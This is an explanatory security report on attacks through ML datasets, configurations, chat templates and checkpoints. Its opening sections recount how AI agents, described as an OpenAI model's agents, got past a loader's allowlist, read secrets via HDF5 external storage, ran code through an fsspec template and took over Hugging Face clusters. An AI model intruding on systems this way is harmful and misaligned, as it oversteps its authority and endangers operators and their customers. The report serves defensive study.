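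When a platform converts uploaded datasets centrally, users can see what is in them without downloading them. The risk of opening the files also moves from every user's machine to one operator, who can isolate the work properly. But that operator's worker must open files from anyone with an account, and users keep asking for more formats. In late 2022, somebody asked Hugging Face to add an HDF5 reader to the viewer's workers because vision datasets often use that format, and mentioned that more than 180,000 GitHub repositories already used the reader.

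By July 2026 Hugging Face had dropped support for publishers' loading scripts in version 4.0 of its `datasets` library, which closed the most obvious way to attack anyone who loaded a dataset. The change made some older datasets unusable until somebody converted them. In September 2025, a user who tried to load BIGPATENT, a collection of patent documents, got an error message that scripts were no longer supported. In a report copied on Hugging Face, the user asked the publisher for a Parquet or Arrow version.

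If a dataset has no script, the loader uses a configuration that lists the dataset's files and assigns them to splits, such as training and test data. The publisher can choose only from options that the loader's developers wrote. In July 2026, those options included reading the worker's own files and evaluating a template.

### From a blocked request to code in a production pod

According to the security company Elastic, the agents first tried to make the worker contact the cloud metadata service. This service, which only the provider's customers' cloud machines can reach, gives programs on a machine details about that machine and often temporary credentials. An outsider who gets the worker to fetch the service's address as if it were part of a dataset may receive those credentials in the output.

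The loader blocked the request because the address was not on its allowlist, the list of addresses it could fetch from. Hatagale reports in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the loader returned an error stating that the address was not a Hugging Face path. A legitimate dataset has no reason to include the metadata address, so a blocked request for it is worth an alert, while an ordinary broken link is not.

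The agents then turned to HDF5, a format for large numerical arrays. An HDF5 file normally contains the numbers and a header that gives each array's dimensions and number type. A feature called external storage lets the header list other files that hold the numbers, so a laboratory can describe huge recordings already on disk without copying them. When a program reads such an array, the HDF5 library opens the listed files on the machine running the program, with that program's permissions.

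Heber, who directs the group that maintains the HDF5 format, explains in *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* (2026) that the agents uploaded valid HDF5 files whose arrays referred to files on Hugging Face's server. The worker read its own local files as if they were the dataset's numbers and returned the contents through the public API. This works for any type of file because each byte can be read as a number from 0 to 255 and converted back later.

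One of the local files exposed the worker's environment variables, the named settings that a process receives when it starts. Operators often use them to pass passwords and tokens to a program. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's statement that the agents obtained secrets, tokens and the worker's source code this way. The source code probably made the next flaw easier to find.

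The allowlist did not stop this attack because it applied only to addresses that the loader fetched. The HDF5 file came from Hugging Face's own site, and the HDF5 library, not the loader, opened the path listed inside it. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) instead places local paths in the dataset's configuration. The difference matters for defence because a check on the configuration would miss a path inside an HDF5 file. Heber's account better explains why Hugging Face names external storage as the cause.

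The second flaw involved fsspec, a Python library that lets programs open files on many storage systems in the same way. The dataset's configuration could select a storage system, and one option, `reference`, assembled a virtual file from pieces of other files, using a list of each piece's location, starting position and length. Such lists can contain thousands of similar entries, so fsspec allows formulas in them, written in the template language Jinja2, and calculates the values when it loads the list.

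The agents put a template in a field meant for a starting position, and the template ran Python code instead of calculating a number. Hacktron's *How an OpenAI Model Hacked Hugging Face*, a reconstruction based on Hugging Face's public patches, adds that a second option, `data`, let the attacker include the whole list in the configuration without hosting it.

The worker checked that the requested path belonged to the dataset's repository, but Hacktron found that it set up the storage system first, so the template could run before the check. The libwebp flaw involved a similar ordering mistake. On Hugging Face's worker, the mistake let an attacker run arbitrary code in a production pod with all of the worker's permissions.

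As in the vLLM attack, quick feedback helped the agents. They could upload a dataset, wait for the worker to process it and read the result through the API. Once they could run code, they also wrote results to datasets they controlled. A service that only reports whether an upload succeeded would have returned much less from the HDF5 read, but it could still have run the template.

### Why the two official accounts differ

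Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) describes two code-execution paths, a "remote-code dataset loader" and a template injection. The company's more detailed *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (July 27, 2026) describes two initial vectors, which Schneier's quotation from it identifies as the HDF5 read and the template injection. A reader of the first account could conclude that Hugging Face's servers were still running publishers' loading scripts. The second account mentions no such script, and the only code execution it describes came from the template.

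The later account is more reliable because the company was still assessing the damage on July 16, and then had eleven more days to decode the agents' files and match their actions to its own logs. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach attributes the changes in the public account to changes in the evidence. The earlier phrase may have been a loose name for a loader that takes its configuration from a remote repository.

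Outside evidence supports some parts of the later account better than others. The description of the template injection is consistent with Hugging Face's code changes, which are public. Heber's explanation of the HDF5 read agrees with Hugging Face's, but it summarises what the HDF Group knew on July 30 and is not a separate forensic examination. noze points out that the timeline is still the victim's own report.

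HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) is an independent account of a later stage. Its researchers recovered 510 files that the agents had left in two public repositories over less than nine hours on July 11 and 12. The files show how the agents moved through the cluster, but the researchers say that neither entry route appears in them. This doesn't contradict the timeline, because the agents were already inside by then.

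### What the worker's access led to

The worker's environment contained secrets and tokens, and its pod held a service-account token, which identifies a program to the Kubernetes API. The worker could also reach the metadata service. The allowlist had stopped the loader from fetching the service's address for an outsider, but code running in the pod could request it directly. Hugging Face blocked pods from reaching the service only after the incident.

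The agents took the node's credentials from the metadata service and used them to authenticate to the cluster as the node. A storage component had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster, and no rule rejected privileged pods, so the agents created one that could write to the node's disk. That gave them full control of the node, and they spread to eleven nodes. One stored secret contained 136 keys and gave them a credential with full administrator rights that Hugging Face had mistakenly shared between clusters. According to Hatagale, the agents went from first running code in the worker to controlling several clusters in about thirteen hours.

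Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* argues that none of these steps would have looked unusual in a security test from 2015. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise holds that, once code was running, the agents advanced mainly by using exposed service credentials. This is a fair account of how the damage spread, although the agents needed the parser flaws to get in. A worker that converts public datasets needs to download files and store the results, but it doesn't need its node's identity. Without that identity, the template injection would have given the agents access to only one pod and its secrets.

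The credentials HiddenLayer found show why expiry dates matter. The agents copied a temporary Amazon credential, valid for about six hours, to a public repository two or three hours after it was issued, so anyone who found it had perhaps four hours to use it. Next to it was a database credential with no expiry date, which would work until somebody replaced it. HiddenLayer reported both to the affected party.

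Hugging Face found that the agents had read the content of five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with the tests the agents were taking. The only other customer records they read were operational data about searches on the dataset server. The company found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the Hub). Its published packages and container images matched their expected fingerprints.

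The agents could have done more than these findings show, because they had write access to source code. They opened a pull request, a proposal to change the code, but according to noze the review found no unauthorised commits or workflow changes. Dubach warns that a log without signs of bulk copying does not prove that no data left. Some internal material did leave, since one file HiddenLayer recovered contained 55 configuration records from Hugging Face's cluster, including details of how an internal service obtained access to source code.

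### Hugging Face's fixes

Hugging Face closed the template route by limiting the worker to the five storage systems that the viewer needed. This removed both `reference` and `data`, and the developers added tests to prevent their return. The restriction is more reliable than searching configurations for suspicious text, because an attacker can write the same template in many ways. It also disadvantages publishers who had used the removed options for legitimate reasons.

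For HDF5, the company changed how its dataset software handles external references. Other patches that Hacktron examined reduce what an attacker could do with a flaw nobody has found yet:

- Kubernetes no longer places a service-account token in the worker's pod automatically.
- The worker runs with fewer operating-system privileges and a filter on its system calls, and it cannot acquire more privileges later.
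- The worker's database login uses Amazon's identity system.

Hugging Face also rebuilt the compromised nodes, replaced the affected credentials and tightened the rules on which pods its clusters accept. The intrusion peaked on a Saturday, and Hatagale reports that the monitoring system had connected the signals but failed to page the staff on call. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one should reach someone within minutes on any day.

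Operators can adapt Hugging Face's regression tests to their own pipelines. Hatagale suggests putting a harmless sum in template syntax into each data field and checking that it comes back unchanged. If the field contains the answer instead, something in the pipeline has evaluated the sum. A similar test for HDF5 uses an array that refers to a harmless file outside the upload, and the worker should reject that reference. Both tests can run automatically whenever a library changes, which is useful because a new version can add storage options or readers.

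### The HDF Group's position

The HDF Group says its library worked as documented and did not run the attacker's code. But Heber accepts that this does not resolve the issue, because services now open HDF5 files from people they don't trust. He wants an explicit profile for untrusted files that denies references to outside resources by default, so an application would have to allow each one.

The proposal also covers HDF5 features other than external storage. A file can link to objects in another file, or present pieces of several files as one array. Some files also need plugins, native code that the library loads at runtime. Heber recommends treating all of these with the same caution and giving readers access to as few files as possible. He also says programs that inspect uploads should list such references without following them.

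Such a default would break some scientific workflows, where a small HDF5 file describes recordings stored next to it. It would also take time to reach the copies of the library inside Python packages, as the libwebp patch did. Hugging Face changed only its own software, so its fix doesn't protect other programs that open strangers' HDF5 files. Those include training pipelines that accept arrays from customers and tools that load older Keras models, which also use HDF5.

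Until such a profile exists, an operator can reject any upload with outside references before reading its arrays. The Python reader h5py lets a program check whether an array uses external storage or combines other files. The operator can also open each upload in a process that can see only that file, so the HDF5 library would find nothing at the path in the header. That process's environment must not contain the secrets either, because Linux exposes a process's environment variables in a file that the process can normally read.

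### Templates as code

Fsspec's use of Jinja2 is one example of how templates and configuration can let an attacker run code. A template is text with gaps that a program fills in. Jinja2 templates can also contain conditions, loops and expressions that look up an object's attributes or call its functions. In Python, even a simple object's attributes lead to its class, and often from there to functions that can start other programs. Someone who writes a template for an ordinary Jinja2 environment can therefore usually run any code they like. Configuration without templates can also let an attacker run code if it names Python objects for a library to create.

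A person who supplies only the values for a template has much less control. Jinja2 inserts each value as text without evaluating it, so template code in a customer's training example does not run. This protection fails if a programmer puts the customer's text into the template itself before rendering. Both versions may produce identical output with ordinary text, so a reviewer should check how the program builds the template.

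A training example may be a list of messages, each labelled as coming from the user or the assistant, but a language model takes as input a single sequence of tokens with special markers between the turns. Each family of models has its own markers, so the publisher normally ships the tokenizer with a chat template, written in Jinja2, that converts the list into that model's format. A fine-tuning job on conversations renders the template for every example.

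A chat template reaches the pipeline even when the operator has taken the usual precautions with a checkpoint. Storing the weights as safetensors does not remove the template, which is in a separate file, and disabling `trust_remote_code` affects only the repository's Python files. The risk from the template depends on how the library renders it.

Transformers uses a restricted Jinja2 environment for chat templates. Jinja2 checks each attribute a template tries to read and each function it tries to call, and blocks access to the internal attributes that usually lead to dangerous functions. The environment also prevents templates from modifying the lists and dictionaries they receive. Ordinary chat templates still work because they only need to loop over messages and join text.

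llama-cpp-python, a library that lets Python programs use llama.cpp, originally rendered chat templates without these restrictions. An attacker could put a malicious template in a model file's metadata, and its code would run when the library used the template to format a conversation (CVE-2024-34359). The file format, GGUF, stores weights as plain arrays, so a user who avoided pickle files could reasonably have thought the model was safe to load. Version 0.2.72 fixed the flaw by rendering templates in the restricted environment.

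CVE-2026-5760 is the same mistake in SGLang, a program for serving language models. Its reranking function, which sorts documents by their relevance to a query, rendered the model's chat template in an ordinary environment. If an attacker got an operator to load a malicious model, a reranking request could then trigger the code in its template. The flaw appeared two years after the llama-cpp-python fix. A program can have it in one function even if its main chat function renders templates safely.

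Jinja2's sandbox, the restricted environment for templates, runs its checks in the same Python process as the template, and the operating system enforces none of them. Versions 3.1.5 and 3.1.6 fixed ways around the checks, so a pipeline with an older version may still be vulnerable. A template can also waste processor time without escaping the sandbox. The sandbox limits a single numerical range to 100,000 steps, but two nested loops of that length make ten billion passes. A process that renders strangers' templates should therefore have a time limit and no credentials.

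A service that fine-tunes only a few families of models can avoid the problem by keeping its own copy of each chat template and ignoring the one in the upload. Chat templates are short enough for an engineer to read in full, and they seldom change once a model is published. The service must still match the template to the model, because the wrong markers would spoil the training data. Searching the installed packages for other uses of Jinja2 is also worthwhile, because the attackers who breached Hugging Face found one in a library for opening files.

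## Configuration files that run code: NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok

The template that let attackers into Hugging Face's systems was in a dataset's configuration. Many models also come with a configuration file, which looks harmless because it contains only names and numbers. In January 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that three libraries published by NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple would run code that a stranger had put in such a file. All three relied on Hydra, an open-source Python tool for configuring programs.

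### Why researchers let configuration choose objects

Configuration files let a researcher change training choices without editing the training script. For example, a researcher comparing two optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training, can set the optimizer in a configuration file and save each file next to its results. If the researcher edited the script before each run instead, it would become hard to tell after a few dozen experiments which version produced which result.

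A configuration file can easily store numbers such as the learning rate. An optimizer is harder because the program has to construct it, and each kind takes different settings. A developer can write a table that links short names to classes, the definitions from which Python constructs objects, but every new optimizer, dataset or layer needs its own entry. Hydra makes this table unnecessary by letting the configuration give a class's full Python name. Yadan started Hydra at Facebook in 2019 to make complex applications easier to build and configure (Yadan, 2026, *Hydra's next chapter*).

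People who share models have a similar need, because the recipient's software must build the same layers before it can load the weights. If the configuration names each component, a library can build the layers automatically.

### What `instantiate()` does with an optimizer

*Configuration Guide*, a set of instructions for a training project that uses Hydra, includes this entry for AdamW, a common optimizer:

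```yaml
optimizer:
  _target_: torch.optim.AdamW
  lr: 0.001
```

Reading this file only produces a structure like a Python dictionary. The program then passes the `optimizer` part to Hydra's `instantiate()` function, together with the model's weights, which the optimizer needs and the file does not contain. Hydra takes four steps:

1. It reads the text in `_target_`, imports the module `torch.optim` and looks there for an object called `AdamW`.
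2. It goes through the other fields. If one of them contains its own `_target_`, Hydra constructs that object too.
3. It turns the fields into named arguments and adds the ones the program supplied. If both set the same argument, the program's value wins.
4. It calls `AdamW` with these arguments and returns the new optimizer.

The result is the same as writing a line of Python that creates an AdamW optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001. A configuration can also describe several objects. In an example from Hydra's documentation, a trainer contains an optimizer and a dataset, and one call to `instantiate()` builds all three.

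### How a settings file becomes a program

In Hydra, `_target_` can name anything that Python can call, including ordinary functions as well as classes. In an example from the documentation, Hydra finds Python's built-in `len` function by name, calls it with a list of three numbers and returns 3, the number of items in the list.

Python has built-in functions that run text as code, and its standard library has functions that start other programs. An attacker who controls `_target_` and the fields next to it can choose one of these functions and supply its arguments, and so run their own code. The attacker doesn't need to exploit a memory error, because `instantiate()` is working as documented.

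Nested entries allow more complicated attacks. Hydra passes the result of an inner call to the outer one, so a configuration file could use one function to read a local file and another to send its contents over the network. Both functions have legitimate uses, and a filter that checked only for functions that run code would miss them.

A training script may stop with an error if the object it received is not an optimizer, but by then Hydra has already called the function named in the configuration file.

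### The three libraries

Unit 42 notified the libraries' developers in April 2025 and published its findings after all three released fixes. The table gives the scale and dates.

| Library | Location of the settings | Models on Hugging Face, January 2026 | Fix | CVE record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | YAML file inside a `.nemo` archive | Over 700 in NeMo format | Version 2.3.2 | CVE-2025-23304, August 13, 2025 |
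| Uni2TS (Salesforce) | `config.json` | Salesforce's models, with hundreds of thousands of downloads, and several adaptations | July 31, 2025 | CVE-2026-22584, January 9, 2026 |
| FlexTok (Apple and the Swiss university EPFL) | `config.json` or safetensors metadata | EPFL's own models, with tens of thousands of downloads | June 2025 | None reported |

NeMo is a library for developing AI models, including speech recognition models. A `.nemo` file is an archive that bundles the weights with a settings file called `model_config.yaml`. NeMo passed those settings to `instantiate()` without checking them, before the model class's own setup code ran. A user could trigger the flaw by opening a local file or by giving NeMo the name of a model on Hugging Face, which NeMo would download and open the same way. Unit 42 believes the flaw had existed since at least 2020.

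The weights in a `.nemo` archive were better protected than the settings in `model_config.yaml`. The weights can be in a PyTorch file that contains pickle data, but PyTorch's restricted loading mode permits only functions on a fixed list. NeMo had no such list for functions named in the settings.

Uni2TS, a library for forecasting models, loads weights only from safetensors files, which cannot contain code. It reads its settings from `config.json` using `huggingface_hub`, Hugging Face's library for downloading and sharing models. For Hugging Face's own model classes, these settings are plain numbers, text and lists, and the code fixes which classes receive them. But `huggingface_hub` also lets other libraries register a function to decode a particular setting. Uni2TS registered one that called `instantiate()`, so an attacker could run code through a repository that contained only safetensors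 and JSON files.

FlexTok, which converts images into tokens, can read its settings from `config.json` or from the metadata in a safetensors file, where every value must be text. To recover lists from that text, FlexTok used a Python function that reads literal values without running code, although a malicious value could exhaust memory or crash the process. FlexTok then passed the decoded settings to `instantiate()`, so code execution was still possible.

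Leaving `trust_remote_code` off did not prevent any of these attacks, because the vulnerable code was in a library the user had already installed. According to Unit 42, Hugging Face did not flag NeMo or safetensors files as potentially unsafe or make their metadata easy to inspect, although it lists the functions that a pickle file refers to.

In October 2025, Unit 42 identified more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, and almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way. Not all of these were necessarily vulnerable, because some may use Hydra only to configure their developers' own training runs and never pass a downloaded file to `instantiate()`. Finding out which were vulnerable would require tracing each library's configuration back to its source.

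As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious files that used these flaws. Its parent company sells a scanner that detects them, so it has little reason to play down the threat, but the scanner cannot check files that attackers send privately. An attack would take little preparation, because developers constantly publish compressed or fine-tuned versions of popular models and an attacker could do the same with altered settings.

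The severity scores differ here too. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23304* (2025) gives the NeMo flaw 7.8 and classes it as a local attack, while OSV's *CVE-2025-23304* (2025) gives it 9.8 and classes it as a network attack. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-22584* (2026) gives the Uni2TS flaw 9.8 (critical), although Unit 42 reports its rating as high. The Uni2TS record appeared more than five months after the fix. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22584* (2026) lists versions up to 1.2.0 as affected.

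### Blocklists, object checks and short lists of classes

After Unit 42's discovery, Hydra's developers added a blocklist of dangerous functions that `_target_` may not name. Hydra compared the text in `_target_` with this list before importing anything. Unit 42 found the check easy to evade because a Python object can have many names. When one module imports another, it keeps a reference that Hydra can follow. For example, one of NeMo's files imports Python's operating-system module, so a name that begins with `nemo` can lead to a blocked function that runs system commands, even though that name isn't on the list.

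Adding the new name to the list does not solve the problem, because any package on the machine may contain more references to blocked functions. The list's maintainers would also have to recognise every function that can do harm, including those in packages they have never seen. Some functions are dangerous only because they call or look up others. Hydra's *Restricted targets* includes Python's `map`, which applies a chosen function to each item in a list, and functions that fetch an object's attribute by name.

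NVIDIA's fix for NeMo uses an allowlist. It searches the configuration for every `_target_`, including nested ones, and checks that each name begins with an approved package, such as NeMo or PyTorch. This check alone would not stop the route through NeMo's own file, so NeMo also imports the object and checks whether it is a subclass of an expected class and whether it comes from an expected module. The operating-system function fails this second check because Python records its module as `posix`, whatever name the configuration used.

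The check on names is still useful because importing a Python module runs its top-level code. Without that check, a configuration could make NeMo import any installed module before the test on the object rejected it. The fix also protects better when its lists are narrow. PyTorch contains functions that load pickle files and compile C++ code, so approving everything in PyTorch would leave those functions available to an attacker.

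FlexTok's developers permit only a short list of classes, so a reviewer can read the whole list and consider what each class does with its arguments. A researcher who invents a new component has to add it to the code before a configuration can use it, but this is a small inconvenience for a published family of models with a fixed set of parts. The developers also changed their documentation to warn users to load models only from trusted sources. Salesforce's fix for Uni2TS similarly permits only modules on an explicit list.

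NeMo still had problems with untrusted files after the configuration fix. OSV's *CVE-2025-33236* (2026) describes another code-injection flaw, made public in February 2026. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in how NeMo parsed checkpoints, and neither record mentions Hydra.

### Hydra's own CVE record

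The fixes in NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok did not change Hydra itself. Hydra's developers had described the blocklist in preview documentation by November 2025, but Unit 42 noted in January 2026 that no release included it. Yadan's account partly explains the delay. He says he left Facebook at the end of 2021, the small team that maintained Hydra later dispersed, and development slowed. More than 40,000 public GitHub repositories still depended directly on Hydra. In August 2026, Yadan announced that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had transferred the project to him.

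The flaw in `instantiate()` received its own number, CVE-2026-68508, on August 21, 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-68508 Detail* (2026) explains that an application could run an attacker's code if it passed an untrusted configuration, command-line setting or model metadata to the function. Red Hat's *Bug 2521165 (CVE-2026-68508)* (2026) rates the severity as high. Hydra 1.3.4 added the blocklist and an environment variable that lets operators exempt particular functions.

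NVD lists the issue as fixed in 1.3.4, but according to Hydra's documentation, the blocklist "is not a complete security boundary". An operator whose scanner reports no flaw in version 1.3.4 could still be running an application that passes untrusted files to `instantiate()`. Unit 42 tested the blocklist before its release, and later versions may have blocked the bypasses it found. Hydra's developers still require trusted configurations for every 1.3 release.

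Hydra's maintainers plan to replace the blocklist with an allowlist, described in *Execution whitelist*. An application's developer will list the permitted targets in the program. An entry can be an exact name or a whole package, but functions in Python's standard library always need exact names. The list must come from the program because a configuration that could also set the list could permit any target.

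The allowlist also covers logging configuration, which can run code without `instantiate()`. Hydra can set up an application's logging, and Python's logging system can import and call objects named in the configuration. An application could therefore run code from an untrusted configuration even if it never constructs its models through Hydra.

A developer who approves a function accepts whatever it can do with the arguments in the file. If the function starts programs, whoever writes the file can choose which program to start. Hydra's developers recommend approving narrow functions written for one purpose. They also warn that approving a package may also approve modules that other installed software has added to it.

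Hydra forbids some functions even if the developer adds them to the allowlist. These include Python's text-formatting functions, because a format string can reach data inside the running program through an object's attributes. Attribute lookups create a similar danger in Jinja2 templates. Hydra also forbids functions that expose the program's internal state, because a configuration could use them to change the allowlist.

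Hydra's *Current breaking changes* lists version 1.4 as a release candidate. In 1.4, an application without an allowlist will still run, with a warning and the old blocklist. In 1.5, it will not run unless the developer turns off the checks with `UNSAFE_DISABLE_EXECUTION_CHECKS`. This gives developers time to list the classes they use, but applications that handle strangers' configurations stay exposed until their developers do so.

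Many users have not even received the blocklist. According to pepy.tech's *hydra-core*, versions 1.3.0, 1.3.2 and 1.3.3, which lack it, made up at least 30% of Hydra's downloads from Python's package index over three months in autumn 2026. Version 1.3.2 alone accounted for 27.7%. The figures include automated software tests, so they do not show how many training systems ran these versions. The third release candidate for 1.4 appeared on October 25, but Python's installer skips release candidates unless the user asks for them.

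### Whether configuration was always trusted

Hydra's developers treat configuration as part of the program. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Hydra-Core package* (2026), which summarises the project's advisory, says that Hydra is not a network service and that an attack requires another application or user to load the attacker's configuration and pass it to `instantiate()`. On this view, Hydra is meant to let a configuration choose a Python function by name, and the flaw is in the libraries that used it on downloaded files.

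This reasonably describes how the three flaws arose. Hydra receives a structure in memory that doesn't show whether it came from the researcher's folder or a stranger's repository, but NeMo's developers knew that their loader downloaded models. TensorFlow's and PyTorch's policies divide responsibility similarly.

The developers of NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok had little warning. Unit 42 reports that the statement about code execution in Hydra's documentation was added only after the flaw was discovered. Users had even less reason for caution, since nothing suggested that the three libraries were safe only with files from trusted sources. CraftedSignal's *Arbitrary Code Execution via hydra.utils.instantiate* (2026) calls the flaw a design-level risk. Three separate teams made the same mistake, which suggests that a function is easy to misuse when it accepts any target by default.

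The maintainers have since moved toward the critics' position. Hydra's *Instantiate target whitelist*, an earlier draft of the guide to the new allowlist, acknowledges that configurations sometimes come with models and checkpoints. It advises framework developers to approve only their own classes and leave each application to approve the rest. A library like NeMo could then construct its standard parts without deciding whether to trust a class that a user wrote.

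### Other training tools that let settings name code

Hydra's changes do not affect tools with their own version of `instantiate()`. The version in LiBai, a toolkit for training large models, looks up whatever `_target_` names, checks only that Python can call it, and calls it with the remaining fields. Torchtune, a fine-tuning library from PyTorch's developers, does much the same with a field called `_component_`.

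The command-line tool of PyTorch Lightning, a library that organises training code, is stricter. Its `class_path` setting also contains a Python name, but where the program expects a particular kind of object, such as an optimizer, Lightning checks that the named class is of that kind. This resembles NeMo's check on the object. Lightning still has to import the class's module to check this.

Axolotl, a tool for fine-tuning language models, reads most of its settings from one YAML file. Its `plugins` setting lists Python classes to import and start. The same file selects the base model and can enable `trust_remote_code`, so whoever writes it can also make Axolotl run Python code from a repository. In 2025, TorchTitan, PyTorch's toolkit for training large models, had a `custom_import` setting that named a module to load. Researchers use these settings to add features without changing the tool,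 and the settings pose little risk when researchers write the file themselves.

A setting that contains only a file path can also be dangerous. LLaMA-Factory, another fine-tuning tool, has a web page where users enter the path to a checkpoint. Versions up to 0.9.3 loaded one of the checkpoint's files without PyTorch's restricted mode, so anyone who could enter a path to a malicious checkpoint could run code on the machine (CVE-2025-53002). Version 0.9.4 fixed the flaw.

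The training script in InstructLab, an open-source tool for customising language models, always enabled `trust_remote_code` when loading a model from Hugging Face, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-6859* (2026). The configuration had no setting to turn this off. An attacker only had to persuade someone to use a malicious model.

### Who writes the configuration

When a laboratory keeps its configuration in the same repository as its training code, anyone who can change the configuration can usually change the code too, so Hydra gives an insider little additional power. The risk is greater if reviewers check configuration changes less carefully than code, or if staff can start jobs through an internal web form that passes their settings to the command line. An attacker with a stolen login for that form could run code on the training cluster.

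A downloaded checkpoint is riskier because a stranger may have written its settings. An operator can open the JSON or YAML file in a text editor before loading the model and look for `_target_`. Safetensors metadata takes slightly more work to inspect, but a short script can read it without loading the weights or calling the model's library. An ordinary model's settings should name only a few classes, most of them from the library the publisher says the model uses.

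Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* describes a scanner that flags models with suspicious code in their Hydra targets, and recommends sandboxing untrusted models. A scanner that searches for suspicious names has the same weakness as a blocklist, so comparing the names with those in the original publisher's file is more reliable. A team that uses only one family of models can keep its own copy of the configuration and take only the weights from each new download. If a layer's size in the weights does not match the configuration, the loading code will normally report an error.

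Customers of a data-only service also supply configuration when they choose settings for a job. A learning rate is harmless if the provider accepts only a number, but free-form settings can be dangerous, such as an "additional model options" field that accepts any JSON. Hydra searches nested fields for `_target_` by default, so if the provider put that JSON inside a larger configuration and passed it to `instantiate()`, the customer could run code on the provider's machine.

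The provider can prevent this by giving every setting a fixed type and range and building the configuration itself. If customers may choose an optimizer, the service can offer a few short names and use a table in its own code to map each name to a class. Paths and model names need similar treatment. The customer can select an uploaded file by an identifier, and the service can look up the file's path.

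## Third-party checkpoints and Hugging Face's safetensors conversion service

Besides the configuration, a typical checkpoint repository on Hugging Face's Hub contains a tokenizer, a chat template, generation settings and the weights, sometimes in two formats. Some publishers add Python code for an unusual architecture, or the state of the training run that produced the model. The table shows what a hostile author could do with each part.

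| Part | Typical file | What a hostile author could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in pickle format | `pytorch_model.bin` | Run code when a program loads the file |
| Weights in safetensors format | `model.safetensors` | Change the model's behaviour, or put dangerous settings in the metadata |
| Training state | `optimizer.pt`, `training_args.bin` | Run code on loading, because these are usually pickle files too |
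| Model configuration | `config.json` | Choose which components a library builds |
| Tokenizer | `tokenizer.json`, `tokenizer.model` | Attack the parser, or alter how text becomes tokens |
| Chat template | `chat_template.jinja` | Run code, if the library renders it without restrictions |
| Generation settings | `generation_config.json` | Change the length and randomness of the model's output |
| Model code | `modeling_*.py` | Run code once the user consents |
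| Helper scripts | `loader.py`, `start.bat` | Run code if the user starts them |

Attackers have also used helper scripts. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated a genuine OpenAI release and showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. Its `loader.py` fetched and ran a program that steals information from Windows machines. The download count does not measure how many people ran the script. No setting in a model library would have protected those who did.

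### Why loading a pickle file runs code

Pickle is Python's general-purpose format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small interpreter in Python's standard library. Most build numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, but others import a function by name and call it with arguments from the file. Python needs these for objects it cannot rebuild from plain values, and a class can choose the function through its `__reduce__` method. *CVE-2025-23298* (Girnus, 2025) calls this a feature because it lets complex objects control how Python saves and restores them.

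A PyTorch checkpoint is normally a ZIP archive. The raw numbers are in separate files, and a pickle file called `data.pkl` contains the instructions for assembling them into tensors. For each tensor, these instructions call a PyTorch function with the tensor's shape, number type and location in the archive. An attacker can add a call to a function that starts another program. Python makes that call while it is still reading the file, so inspecting the loaded object afterwards can't prevent it.

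Girnus found that a function in Transformers4Rec, NVIDIA's library for building recommendation systems, passed checkpoints to PyTorch's `torch.load` without the restricted mode. The function restores the state of an earlier training run. In Girnus's demonstration, a malicious checkpoint ran an operating-system command before the library had loaded any weights. Girnus warns that processes that load checkpoints in production often have high privileges. NVIDIA published the flaw as CVE-2025-23298 in August 2025, about twelve weeks after Girnus reported it. NVIDIA's fix added a loading function that rebuilds only objects of approved classes.

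Restricted loading, the mode that PyTorch recommended, has also failed. OSV lists every PyTorch version before 2.6.0 as affected by CVE-2025-32434, which let a checkpoint run code in that mode. *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) reports a memory error in the same mode, which PyTorch's security team dismissed as out of scope in January 2026. The error resembles CVE-2026-24747, the checkpoint flaw described earlier, but Cherny does not connect the two. Cherny also found that several of NeMo's model importers had `trust_remote_code` permanently switched on, so a repository's Python code ran without the user's consent (CVE-2025-33236). In Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models, a malicious repository could run its code even with `trust_remote_code` off. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*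 (Mascellino, 2026) attributes three CVE records to the library checking for custom code at a different point from where it loaded the code. Hugging Face moved the check to the loading step in version 0.38.0, released in May 2026.

### What a safetensors file contains

A safetensors file has no instructions for a program to execute. Its first eight bytes give the length of a header. The header is JSON text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and it can also include text metadata. The tensors' numbers fill the rest of the file. For the embedding table used as an example earlier, the header could contain this entry:

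```json
"embedding.weight": {
  "dtype": "BF16",
  "shape": [32000, 4096],
  "data_offsets": [0, 262144000]
}
```

For a two-dimensional tensor of two-byte values, the loader multiplies the dimensions together, then by two, and checks that the result equals the length of the byte range stated in the header. The next tensor must start where the previous one ends. No field in the header names a function for the loader to call. PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains that the library also refuses headers larger than 100 MB, which stops a malformed file from exhausting memory during parsing.

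Hugging Face, EleutherAI and a third organisation commissioned the security company Trail of Bits to audit the safetensors library. Two consultants carried out the audit over a week in March 2023. EleutherAI's summary, *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, reports that they found no critical flaw leading to code execution. They did find gaps in the library's checks. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) explain in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* that the library ignored any data after the last tensor, so an attacker could append a whole Keras model to a safetensors file. One program could then load the safetensors model and another the Keras model from the same file. To demonstrate the problem, the auditors made their PDF report also work as a ZIP archive containing four such files.

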